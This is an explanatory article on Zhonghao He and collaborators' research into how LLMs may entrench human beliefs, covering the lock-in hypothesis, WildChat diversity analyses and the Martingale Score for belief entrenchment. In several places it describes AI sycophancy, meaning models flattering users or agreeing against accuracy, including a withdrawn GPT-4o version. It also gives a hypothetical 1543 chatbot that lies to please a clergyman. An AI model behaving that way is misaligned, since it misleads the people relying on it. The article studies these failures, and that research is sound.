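# Zhonghao He's research on how AI affects human belief and truth-seeking

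## Who Zhonghao He is and what he asks about AI and human belief

Zhonghao He (何忠豪) is an early-career researcher in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve human intentions and values. He studies how people's beliefs are affected as they increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read, ask questions and argue. With collaborators, chiefly Tianyi (Alex) Qiu, he asks whether these systems narrow and entrench people's beliefs, and how AI could instead help people reason.

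The concern starts with a feedback loop in which LLMs learn people's beliefs from their writing and repeat them to a very large number of users, who then write more text that the next models learn from. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) liken this loop to an echo chamber and hypothesise that it makes people's beliefs less diverse and could fix false ones in place. Qiu and Tejasveer Chugh had earlier argued in a Manifund grant proposal, *Operationalizing value lock-in from frontier AI systems*, that if AI entrenches today's values, it also entrenches their mistakes, for instance about which beings can feel. They called this an existential risk, but their estimates of its probability varied by more than a factor of ten. Their case for the research therefore rested mostly on the size of the possible loss and on how few people were studying it, which they put at under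 five full-time posts in the alignment community.

### Career and collaborators

Before entering the field, he earned a bachelor's degree in English from Shantou University in China and spent some time as an entrepreneur. From September 2022 to July 2025 he was enrolled in a master's course in AI ethics at the University of Cambridge. During that time he co-wrote a long survey of AI alignment, a paper on the harms of increasingly agentic systems (ones that pursue goals with little step-by-step instruction), and a paper on using methods from neuroscience in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

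His latest known affiliation is the University of Oxford. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a January 2026 paper by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, lists it without a department or post. The paper gives a theoretical account of how language models can become more accurate without outside feedback. *Zhonghao He*, an undated profile from CHIA at Cambridge, still describes him as a master's student and lists him on an early-career committee.

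Qiu is a co-author on nearly all of He's work on belief. The Foresight Institute's profile *Tianyi Alex Qiu* describes Qiu's focus as alignment research that raises "human truth-seeking and moral progress", which is close to He's description of his own aims. He's CV also lists Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington, who worked with both of them on lock-in, and Maarten Sap and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University, who worked with them on the Martingale Score, a statistical test of AI reasoning. With Andreea Bobu of MIT, He co-leads a project on inferring what a person wants and how much that person understands. Open Philanthropy paid for his master's degree, and Cosmos gave him a 2025 grant for truth-seeking AI. His other funders include Manifund, Lambda and the Foresight Institute.

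The work on belief began as a project in October 2024. In a CV from the following month, He (2024) describes a team that he and Qiu had founded, with Kleiman-Weiner as advisor, to study what they called "AI influence". They later named the project Prevail. The CV lists value lock-in, knowledge collapse and value collapse as its concerns, and supports them with an analogy to model collapse, the decay that can occur when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. He reasoned that as AI mediates more human communication, human knowledge and values could collapse in a similar way, and the damage would be worse. The analogy is imperfect because people, unlike a model in repeated training, can also be corrected by the world outside the text. How much that correction helps is an empirical question, so the team planned simulations, experiments with human subjects, and interventions.

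### Two questions and a wider aim

Zhonghao He lists two "Hamming problems" on his website. The term comes from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them. The first problem on the website is whether feedback loops between humans and LLMs will cause lock-in, a state in which a belief or value is dominant and persistent, and its alternatives have become marginal or vanished. The second is whether anyone can train truth-seeking AI when AI agents start to mediate almost all the information people take in.

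The condition about agents matters because once an agent chooses the articles, reads them and reports back, the reader has little to compare its report with. Any bias in how the agent weighs evidence then passes straight to the reader, whereas someone who reads a chatbot's summary today can still open the article behind it. The second question would therefore matter even if the answer to the first were no.

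"Truth-seeking" means more than honesty. A forum post, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, illustrates the difference with an imaginary chatbot from 1543, trained mostly on church texts. A user asks it whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun.

- A dishonest chatbot reasons that Copernicus is probably right, expects the user, a clergyman, to be angry, and answers that the idea is false.
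- An honest chatbot that does not seek truth reasons that the idea contradicts the Pope, concludes that it is false, and reports that conclusion faithfully.
- A truth-seeking chatbot reasons that astronomical observations are better evidence than the Pope's word, and answers that the idea might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

Honesty concerns whether what a system tells the user matches what it concluded, while truth-seeking concerns how it reached that conclusion, and in particular whether it can reason its way out of something it absorbed in training. The same post acknowledges that a model should not challenge everything it has learned on every occasion, and that limiting it to changes that lead towards the truth requires a workable definition of truth, which is easy to find in mathematics and hard to find in philosophy.

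Both questions are part of a wider aim, which is to build AI for moral progress and for human excellence, or *arete*, the Greek word for being good at what one is and does. He thinks this requires mechanism design, the craft of setting rules so that people who each follow their own interests still produce a good result. He thinks it also requires tools that help individuals reason and so "better exercise their agency". For example, one AI assistant might write a student's essay, while another asks the student for the best objection to the essay's thesis and waits for an answer. The first assistant produces a better essay that evening, but the student may learn more from the second. A developer who trains on users' immediate reactions will probably end up with the first kind of assistant.

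### The basic concepts

Training on such reactions is called preference learning. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more of what people liked. If a user asks whether to quit a job and gives the reply a thumbs-up, that rating becomes training data. Because people often like to hear that they are right, a model trained on their ratings can drift into sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its answers less accurate. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might praise the bold vision behind a plan for a restaurant with no parking and no passing trade, instead of pointing out those problems.

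An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear their own views repeated and so grow surer of them. It can form without AI, as in a group chat of football fans who are all convinced that one referee hates their club. By the end of the season, each member has heard the charge a hundred times, though nobody in the chat has new evidence about the referee.

Zhonghao He is concerned about a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn from the people they have influenced. For example, many cooks wrongly believe that searing meat seals in the juices. Suppose an LLM learns this from recipe sites and repeats it to thousands of home cooks, some of whom repeat it on their blogs. The next model's training data then contains more pages supporting the claim, although no one has tested it again.

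Bayesian updating is the standard against which He and his co-authors measure all this. It means revising a probability in proportion to new evidence, by Bayes' theorem. Say a woman leaving home puts the chance of rain at 30%. Dark clouds appear on 80% of the mornings that turn wet and on 20% of the mornings that stay dry. If she looks up and sees dark clouds, her new estimate should be

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63,

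or 63%. If the sky is clear, the same calculation gives about 10%. On her own figures she will see dark clouds 38% of the time and a clear sky 62% of the time, and the average of the two new estimates, weighted by those chances, is 30% again. Before she looks up, then, she has no reason to expect her estimate to rise on average, or to fall. If her friends notice that she always comes back from the window surer of whatever she thought before, something other than the sky is moving her beliefs.

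### Sycophancy, biased reasoning and echo chambers as one kind of problem

He groups LLM sycophancy, confirmation bias in reasoning models (LLMs that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer), social-media echo chambers and polarisation together as "positive feedback loop" problems. "Positive" has its engineering meaning here, which is that a change amplifies itself, as when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker and each sound comes back louder. In these problems, part of each change in belief comes from the existing belief, whereas a Bayesian's change would come from the evidence alone.

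The loop runs in a different place in each case. With confirmation bias in a reasoning model, it runs inside a single answer. The model leans towards a conclusion, writes reasons for it, and then conditions its next sentence on those reasons. With sycophancy, the loop runs between one user and one model. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* calls sycophancy the human-AI analogue of confirmation bias, since the model's replies move the user further towards what the user already thought. On social media, the loop runs through many people and a recommender, the software that picks what each of them sees next.

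These loops can also reinforce one another. In one test from the post, the user favored the false but easily defended answer to a two-choice question without giving a reason. The models became less accurate and less likely to mention the better but less obvious considerations on the other side. The user's opinion apparently biased the models' written reasoning as well as their final reply, although the test could not rule out that they weighed considerations they never wrote down.

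The main limit of the grouping concerns effects on society as a whole. A recommender gives different users different things, so each can grow surer of their views while they drift apart. A single LLM that serves millions of people can push them all the same way. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) accordingly treats these as separate threats: "belief homogenization", in which similarly tuned models narrow the range of public ideas, and "belief reinforcement", in which personalised and sycophantic exchanges confirm what each user already thinks. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which has thirty authors including He, argues that feedback loops already drive homogenisation and may later lead to fragmentation.

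"Lock-in" can refer to individuals becoming more stubborn in their views or to a whole society converging on the same ones. A perfectly sycophantic model could cause the first but not the second, because it would agree with socialists and libertarians alike and leave the variety of opinion in society unchanged. Both could happen if a model confirms users' firm views and gives everyone the same stock ideas on everything else, but that is a conjecture. A study that measures only the variety of ideas in a population could miss individuals becoming more stubborn, and one that tests only individual stubbornness could miss convergence.

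A common structure also doesn't guarantee that one fix will work for every failure. The forum post lists seven ways of failing to seek truth, including confirmation bias and hidden sycophancy, and reports very little carry-over between its measures. When models trained on one measure were tested in other settings, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Only changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) helped across the board. The post presents these results as preliminary, but they suggest that He's label is more useful for identifying the problem than for choosing a fix.

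### "AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas"

*AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, states the concern most broadly. It calls AI an "epistemic technology", one that bears on what people know and believe, including about morality. It describes AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. An LLM produces information when it drafts a news article, mediates it when it summarises ten articles for a reader, and receives it when its developer trains it on what readers write and rate. Printing presses and broadcasters had the first two roles long ago. The third creates a feedback loop, because the system's later output then depends on people whom its earlier output has already influenced.

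The next steps in the argument are that the pipelines developers use to build AI contain mechanisms of hidden influence on people's ideas, and that societal dynamics amplify this influence. The result could be dangerous, though early intervention may reverse it. Preference learning is a natural example of such a mechanism, since a developer who trains a model on thumbs-up ratings may unintentionally make it more likely to agree with users. As an example of amplification, office workers who never use a chatbot might pick up its stock opinions from colleagues who do.

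The position paper argues for investigating the problem, and the amplification step in its argument seems the most open to doubt. Societies damp ideas as well as amplify them, because people contradict one another, check claims against experience, and get bored with what everyone is saying. A small tilt in a model stays small or fades if these damping forces are stronger than the amplifying ones, but it compounds if they are weaker or if AI weakens them. Yang and colleagues give one reason to fear that it will compound. They list feedback loops with two other mechanisms, persuasion and "cognitive offloading" (leaving one's thinking to a machine), and argue that the three probably strengthen one another. Someone who has stopped checking claims, for example, does less to damp a feedback loop.

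## 2025: the lock-in hypothesis, its model and its evidence

In a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, joint first authors Qiu and He and their colleagues try to find the tipping point between damping and amplification. They state a strong form of the lock-in hypothesis, in which the feedback loop "will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs" that will then be hard to shift with contrary evidence. They argue for it with a mathematical model, a simulation that uses LLMs in place of people, and an analysis of real chatbot logs.

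### The model: counting the same evidence twice

Suppose N agents all want to know the same number, say the height of a hill. In each round every agent takes a measurement with some random error. An agent's private estimate is the average of its own measurements. The precision p of that estimate (the reciprocal of its variance, so a measure of how sure the agent may be) grows by the same amount each round. Agents also listen to one another. Each holds an aggregate belief, which combines the private estimate with what the agent has heard, and the precision q of that belief follows the rule

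q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t).

The trust matrix W gives the weight each agent puts on every other agent's aggregate belief. A weight of 0 means ignoring the belief, and 1 means taking it at face value. The aggregate estimate is an average of the sources, each counted in proportion to its weighted precision.

To represent chatbot use, Qiu and colleagues make one agent the LLM and the other N−1 its users, who talk only to it. The LLM gives each user a weight λ1, which represents the strength of preference learning, and each user gives the LLM a weight λ2. A round trip from the users to the LLM and back therefore multiplies old confidence by (N−1)λ1λ2. If that product is above 1, the group settles on a wrong value with probability 1. If it is 1 or less, the group reaches the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product past 1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

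The cause is double counting. A user treats the LLM's answer as a second opinion, although that answer is partly based on her own opinion. She becomes more confident than her evidence justifies, the LLM learns from her overconfidence, and its next answer is even more confident.

A single agent that hears its own estimates echoed back illustrates the arithmetic. If its private precision grows as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its trust in the echo is 2, its total precision runs 1, 4, 11, 26, and reaches 2,036 after ten rounds, although it has taken only ten measurements. Old estimates double in weight each round, while each new private estimate has only one more unit of weight than the last, so the first two private estimates permanently keep half of the total weight. The agent eventually becomes about as accurate as someone with three measurements, but far surer than someone with two thousand. If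 its trust in the echo is 0.5 instead, old estimates halve in weight each round and the influence of the early ones approaches zero. The agent is still overconfident, by a factor of about two in precision, but its estimate converges on the truth.

The main theorem is misstated. As printed, it concerns the private estimate, which converges on the truth regardless of what others believe, because it is a plain average of independent measurements. The theorem is evidently meant to concern the aggregate belief, which is what the proof in the appendix tracks.

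The theorem implies that the frozen answer will be "false" in the sense that it will differ from the true one, but it doesn't give the size of the gap. If a hundred users start with independent and unbiased measurements, most of their errors cancel in the early rounds, and the group freezes close to the truth. The model doesn't cover the worrying case, in which the early evidence misleads everybody in the same direction and the loop entrenches that first impression before better evidence arrives.

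How far the result applies to real chatbots depends on how people decide how much to trust them. Qiu and colleagues assume in their model that users don't know the LLM has learned from them. They defend this assumption by noting that people tend to see LLMs as objective third parties, and that developers treat users' preferences as if the LLM had never influenced them. The assumption seems plausible, since even a well-informed user could hardly work out how much of an answer came from people who had heard the same answer before.

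The role of group size is more doubtful. Read literally, the threshold implies that any LLM with millions of users is far past it. The authors reply in a footnote that people scale down their trust as a group grows, so a poll of five million may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If an LLM gives its users a fixed total weight, however many there are, then N drops out of the condition. The appendix extends the result to trust that varies between people and over time, but only if trust changes slowly and the combined product stays above 1 throughout. The extension therefore doesn't cover users who stop relying on the LLM after catching it in enough mistakes.

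The agents also never check one belief against the other. They keep measuring indefinitely, but an agent carries on as before even when its thousand measurements plainly contradict its aggregate belief, which a person might notice. Qiu and colleagues name fact-checking and LLM abilities that don't come from human data as forces that work against lock-in, but leave open how these interact with the loop.

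*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models people judging online information with the help of an AI's prediction, and suggests that a group can go wrong even without a feedback loop. When everyone sees the same prediction, the judgments of those who over-trust it immediately converge. Giving each user an independent AI prediction raised the simulated group's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.99 when the AI was strong, and from 0.77 to 0.88 when it was weak. This differs from personalisation, because an LLM that learns from its user is not an independent source. Qiu and colleagues expect personalisation merely to shrink the echo chamber to one person.

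### The simulation: a hundred LLMs and an authority

To test whether opinions expressed in words behave the same way, the paper replaces the agents with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy starts with a short opinion drawn from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and ask others to argue against it. The four topics are whether public discourse has become stupider since Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was a disaster for American politics, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court.

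Another copy plays an authority. It reads the agents' opinions and states its own, and each agent then revises its view based on how much trust the experimenters have assigned it. GPT-4.1 scores every opinion from 0 to 1, with 0 and 1 representing the two most extreme stances on the topic. In the Ginsburg run, the opinions began in two camps, and after 200 rounds almost all of them were near 0.9. Opinions on all four topics ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and the authors report the same pattern across eight runs.

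Much of this could follow from the set-up. No news, data or personal experience enters after the first round, and a closed group that keeps copying from itself will tend to lose opinions, whether or not the remaining ones are good. The instructions push in the same direction by telling the agents that the authority has expertise, limiting each belief to fewer than ten words, forbidding the answer that the issue is complex, and demanding an unambiguous stance. The drift to the extremes may come as much from those instructions as from the loop. The topics are also matters of judgement, so the runs show agreement but can't show that the agents agreed on something false. The authors want future simulations to include new empirical evidence, because a belief is only locked in if it resists such evidence.

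In their appendix, Qiu and colleagues describe a simulation design that they abandoned after it gave a misleading result. Simulated users questioned an LLM tutor and then edited a shared list of 100 statements. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the whole list, "research integrity" in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the rule that cut the list back to 100 items, and they concluded that the rule was the main cause.

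Real people may also stay more diverse than LLMs do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of humans and AIs balanced creativity and diversity better. The agents in the lock-in simulation have contact only with the authority, but in the simulations of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an LLM's effect on group opinion depended on how varied people's contacts were, and personalised LLMs had the largest effect.

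### WildChat: what people typed into ChatGPT

The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, logs from a website that gave users free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to record their conversations. The lock-in paper uses 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users, recorded over about a year in 2023–24 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Qiu and colleagues ask whether the ideas in users' messages became less diverse over time, and whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model.

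They first had an LLM list the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all, and arranged these in a tree with specific concepts at the tips and broad themes near the root. Most of the tests use the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion, which the paper calls "value-laden". The main measure, lineage diversity, takes pairs of concepts at random and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the tree and B the number in that shared branch, then

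diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T.

In a tree of 10,000 concepts where a typical pair shares a branch of 100, the average of T/B is 100 and the score is 0.5. Completely unrelated concepts score 1 and identical ones score 0.

Because the formula averages T/B before taking the logarithm, a few exact repeats can strongly affect the score. In the same tree, if 99% of pairs had nothing in common and 1% were identical, the score would again be about 0.5. *RAW* (2026), a study of how LLMs refuse requests, found that WildChat users often resubmit nearly identical prompts. In its largest sample, which oversampled risky prompts, 92.9% of 36,410 conversations came from an internet address that appeared more than once. The lock-in paper removed 97,809 conversations as suspected automated traffic, but only where the opening matched more than 75 others, so it would have kept the conversations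 of one person who reran a prompt twenty times.

The results were mixed. Over the year, value-laden diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Diversity across all concepts fell for both models.

The test for a change of trend gave the hypothesis better support. It fits one curve to the data before a version switch and another to the data after it, and checks whether the slopes differ where the curves meet. The reasoning is that most other influences change smoothly, so a sharp bend on the day of a switch was probably caused by the switch. The trend in value-laden diversity bent downwards at all three switches with usable data, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. The later GPT-3.5 result is fragile, because only one of the five alternative measures and filters gave a significant fall at that switch, and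 one pointed upwards.

The authors then followed the most active 1% of users and tested whether each person's diversity was lower after a switch, controlling for the date, the person's identity and other factors. All six estimates of this effect were negative, and two were significant. The estimate for the paper's main measure, based on 181 users, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

These findings don't quite match the abstract, which reports "sudden but sustained drops in diversity" after new releases. When a trend bends downwards, diversity can still be rising, only more slowly. The per-user estimates do test for a lasting fall, but their support for it is weaker. The lay summary by Qiu and colleagues goes further than the abstract and describes "noticeable and sustained drops" immediately after new versions appeared. The body of the paper is more careful. It describes the results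 as early-stage evidence and says that the authors don't yet know why diversity falls. In an earlier workshop abstract, Qiu and colleagues wrote that signs of diversity loss in ChatGPT usage data had prompted the study. If those signs came from WildChat, the same data both suggested the hypothesis and tested it.

A harder problem is that the method records topics rather than beliefs. In the paper's example, a user asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it. The resulting list contains "reality shifting" and "government", plus related concepts that the LLM supplied, such as "conspiracy theory" and "spirituality", but it doesn't record whether the user believes any of this. Two people arguing for and against abortion would produce nearly the same list, and a population could move from an even split to unanimity without changing its score.

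The score can also change because people start using the chatbot for different tasks. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied a later and larger release of WildChat and found that the share of requests to generate text rose from 22.8% to 55.3%, while simple factual look-ups fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. They compared these logs with those of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that WildChat over-represents expert "power" users and contains a lot of automated traffic. This undercuts the lock-in paper's assumption that WildChat resembles ChatGPT use at large. In the Copilot data, most of the overall trends came from new users with different habits, while individuals changed little. Of the lock-in paper's two analyses, the one that follows individuals is therefore more informative, but its results are weaker.

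Habit could also explain why diversity falls within one person's messages. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that users' requests and phrasing grow more alike from session to session. That would produce a gradual decline with no change in belief, but it would not easily explain an extra fall when a new version arrives.

### Later evidence on AI and the diversity of ideas

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, questioned 27 LLMs released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The variety of claims had grown substantially over time, whereas one might expect it to shrink if each generation of LLMs learned from people whom the last one had made more alike. Yet every model still offered less variety than the top 40 Google results for the same topic,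 and larger models offered less than smaller ones. Someone who gives up web search for a chatbot may therefore see a narrower range of claims, even though chatbots' answers have become more varied.

Similar wording can also hide different ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs submitted to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, the programs' variable names and routine steps grew more alike. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a random seed, an arbitrary starting number, used 42, a reference to a Douglas Adams joke. But the programs' approaches to the problem stayed as varied as before. Burtch suggests that people's work converges only in the choices they leave to the AI. If the same is true of beliefs, the danger would depend on how often people let an LLM decide what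 they think. The finding may not carry over to beliefs, though, because Kaggle rewards contestants who stand out, unlike most conversations about politics or morals.

In small experiments, people have already begun to delegate their opinions to AI. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI representatives deliberate on behalf of their users. Opinions that the representatives wrote on their own were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions based on an interview with the user about the topic (0.649). In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions in one deliberation began with the same words.

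According to the University of Chicago, a *Nature* study by James Evans and colleagues of 41.3 million papers found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while AI adoption shrinks the range of topics under study by 4.63%. The reported explanation is that AI draws researchers to fields with plenty of data. This mechanism differs from the one in the lock-in hypothesis because it doesn't require a model to learn beliefs from scientists and repeat them.

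An AI can also widen a discussion if its designers build it to do so. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which a bot joined ten-minute group discussions about AI in healthcare and introduced arguments that nobody had yet raised. The bot increased the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI.

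Convergence isn't always a bad sign. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that opinions within a group converged most when members had prepared with an AI that prompted them to reflect, though the average participant's opinion moved about as far as in the other groups. People may have converged because they understood one another better or because the AI steered them, and measuring diversity alone can't show which. In *The Variance Paradox* (2025), Ghafouri predicts on theoretical grounds that AI will first reduce diversity and later increase novelty, if people actively select and recombine its output. A year of logs might cover only the first phase.

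A direct test of the lock-in hypothesis would need to follow people's beliefs through successive models that learn from them, and none of these studies does that. Other researchers don't always treat the hypothesis as untested. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites the lock-in paper among works indicating that homogenisation is "a structural property of current LLMs". *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) is more cautious. It gives reasons to expect tighter feedback loops in conversational AI than in social media, and calls the idea a hypothesis.

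## Late 2025: a score for whether AI reasoning follows evidence

The lock-in study was about what happens to ideas as they pass through many people. He (2025), in *Zhonghao CV Technical 2025*, dates the next project to January 2025, while that study was still under way. The new project was about a narrower question, whether a single LLM's beliefs follow the evidence as it reasons through a problem or it just becomes more confident in its initial view.

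*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) calls the second outcome "belief entrenchment" and defines it as a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing leanings, regardless of evidence. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He and Qiu share first authorship, and Shirado and Sap supervised the work.

The word "systematic" matters because a single case is weak evidence of bias. If a model starts at 70% that a party will win an election, recalls a run of good polls, and ends at 80%, the increase could reflect bias or sound reasoning. If the model keeps moving further toward the side it started on across many questions, bias becomes the more likely explanation.

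### How the score works

The test uses the Martingale property: a Bayesian's current belief does not predict the direction of the next change. If the woman checking the sky for rain could foresee that she would become surer, she ought to be surer already. In symbols, where Δb is the change in belief,

E[Δb | prior = p] = 0 for every p between 0 and 1.

To check this, He and colleagues record a model's belief before and after reasoning on many questions, and fit a straight line:

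change in belief = β1 × prior + β0 + error.

The slope β1 is the Martingale Score. A score of 0.1 means that when the initial belief on one question is 10 percentage points higher than on another, the change in belief is on average one point higher too. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answers, so the method also works on moral and political questions.

Suppose a model's priors on three questions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and its beliefs then change by −0.06, 0 and +0.06. From the lowest prior to the highest, the change rises by 0.12 and the prior rises by 0.6, so the score is 0.12/0.6, or 0.2. If the changes are +0.05, −0.10 and +0.05 instead, the beliefs with the lowest and highest priors change by the same amount, so the score is 0.

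The second case shows how a model could score 0 while violating the Martingale property. If those three changes were averages over many questions, anyone could predict from the prior which way the model would move. A model that raised every belief by 0.1 would also score 0, because β0 absorbs a constant shift. The paper proves only that the property implies a slope of zero, not the converse.

### Models, questions and a judge

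The main experiments use six models from 2024–25: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, two from DeepSeek (R1 and V3) and two from Meta's Llama 4 family (Scout and Maverick). The questions come from three domains:

- forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, two sites where people predict future events;
- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, the source of the lock-in simulation's topics;
- decisions on papers submitted to ICLR, with the model in the role of the official who reads the abstract and reviews and then accepts or rejects.

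The models reason either by chain of thought, written out in steps, or by debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides. They are given no system prompt, one that tells them to consider that they may be wrong (the critical-thinking prompt), or one that tells them to argue only for their existing belief (the prior-conforming prompt). There are 108 combinations in total. In all of them, the model works only with the question, any material supplied with it, and its own reasoning. It can't search for anything, and the paper leaves the question of how models respond to new outside evidence for later work.

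He and colleagues use a separate judge model, GPT-4o, to read the reasoning and assign a probability before the first step and after each one. They use a judge because they consider models' own reports of confidence poorly calibrated. Two people repeated the judge's task on a small sample, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 on 20 problems and 0.72 on 18. For three other LLM judges, the correlations were between 0.75 and 0.78. He and colleagues conclude that judge bias is highly unlikely to explain their results.

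This check is weaker than it looks, because it compares levels of belief while the score depends on small changes in them. Another problem is that the instructions tell the judge to give its own probability, "as an independent third-party observer". So for five of the six models, the "prior" is GPT-4o's initial estimate, and the score measures how far another model's reasoning moves GPT-4o in the direction it already leaned. This hardly matters when the two models lean the same way, but the paper doesn't report how often they do.

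### The results

With chain of thought, 51 of 54 scores were positive. Each cell in the table gives the average of 18 individual scores from the paper, with plus and minus signs kept, and how many of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

| Domain | Chain of thought | Significant | Debate | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 15 | −0.01 | 0 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 18 | 0.07 | 4 |
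| Paper decisions | 0.06 | 17 | 0.14 | 11 |

Zhonghao He and colleagues report average chain-of-thought scores of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper decisions. Their individual scores for paper decisions average 0.086 only if one ignores the minus signs. With the signs kept, the average is 0.057.

These numbers apply to each step of reasoning, so even small ones can add up. If every step followed the same rule, ten steps at 0.04 would compound to a slope of about 0.48, and a question that started 20 points above the average would end about 30 points above it.

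The paper reports, based on a regression on the pooled data, that debate reduces entrenchment. The table supports this for forecasting and r/ChangeMyView, but not for paper decisions, where all 18 debate scores were positive and their average was higher than with chain of thought. No debate score in forecasting was significant, but this is weak evidence that entrenchment was absent, because the debate scores are much less precise. For example, DeepSeek V3's score of −0.093 in a forecasting debate was not significant, while DeepSeek R1's +0.012 with chain of thought was.

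On value questions, the authors write that the score is "always higher" in r/ChangeMyView than in forecasting for the same model and prompt. This holds in 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception is DeepSeek R1 debating under the critical-thinking prompt, which scored −0.062 on r/ChangeMyView and +0.012 in forecasting, though neither score was significant. The abstract names forecasting as an example of a domain more prone to entrenchment, but the authors' analysis found it the least prone.

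Telling the models to think critically helped little. The paper's average scores are 0.072 with that prompt, 0.075 with none and 0.082 with the prior-conforming prompt, and the margins of error overlap. These averages seem to ignore minus signs. With the signs kept, the prior-conforming prompt has the lowest average (0.064), although it was meant to produce entrenchment.

The prompt worked as intended in forecasting with chain of thought, where it doubled the average from 0.031 to 0.062. But in paper decisions, three of the six models had negative scores with it, the only negative scores among the 54. This may be because the model and the judge, GPT-4o, can start out leaning different ways. If GPT-4o first leaned towards acceptance, a model that leans towards rejection and argues only for rejection will pull GPT-4o away from its first impression.

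More specific instructions may do better than a general call to be critical. In *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026), eleven LLMs tried to discover a hidden rule about triples of numbers by proposing triples and getting feedback on whether each one fitted. The models tended to propose triples that fitted their current guess. Instructions adapted from interventions for people raised the share of rules the models discovered from 42% to 56%. The models in the Martingale study, however, received no such feedback.

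He and colleagues also ran some tests on the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 for being sycophantic. With chain of thought and no system prompt, it scored 0.070 on r/ChangeMyView, against 0.067 for the version in the main experiments. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed somewhat, but the score showed little sign of the sycophancy that had alarmed users. This is unsurprising, since the test didn't include a user for the model to flatter.

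### Does entrenchment make answers worse?

Forecasts can be checked against what happened. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and the outcomes, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports a score of 0.15 for the human crowd and scores between 0.20 and 0.27 for the models it tested.

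In forecasting by chain of thought, forecasts from combinations with a Martingale Score near 0 scored slightly better than 0.25, and those from combinations near 0.04 scored worse. Across combinations, higher Martingale Scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, even after controlling for domain, model, prompt and reasoning technique. The comparison uses the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so it treats predictable movement away from a prior as just as faulty as entrenchment. The result therefore supports a link between predictable updating and inaccuracy, but only indirectly supports one between entrenchment and inaccuracy.

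He and colleagues write that in forecasting they "demonstrated the causality" between entrenchment and accuracy. A regression across combinations can't show causation, even with controls. The closest thing to an experiment is the prior-conforming prompt, which the researchers imposed themselves. But that prompt also forbids the model to mention any opposing consideration, and this omission could make its forecasts worse however it updates.

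A rough calculation also suggests that entrenchment alone would do limited damage to accuracy. Suppose a model starts with well-calibrated probabilities, learns nothing, and pushes each one away from the average by a fraction k of its distance. Its Brier score then worsens by k² times the variance of the starting probabilities. With k = 0.48, from the ten steps above, and a standard deviation of 0.2, the score worsens by about 0.009, compared with a gap of 0.07 between the best and worst models in the forum post. Another factor, such as weaker knowledge of the subject, might produce both the high Martingale Scores and a good part of the inaccuracy.

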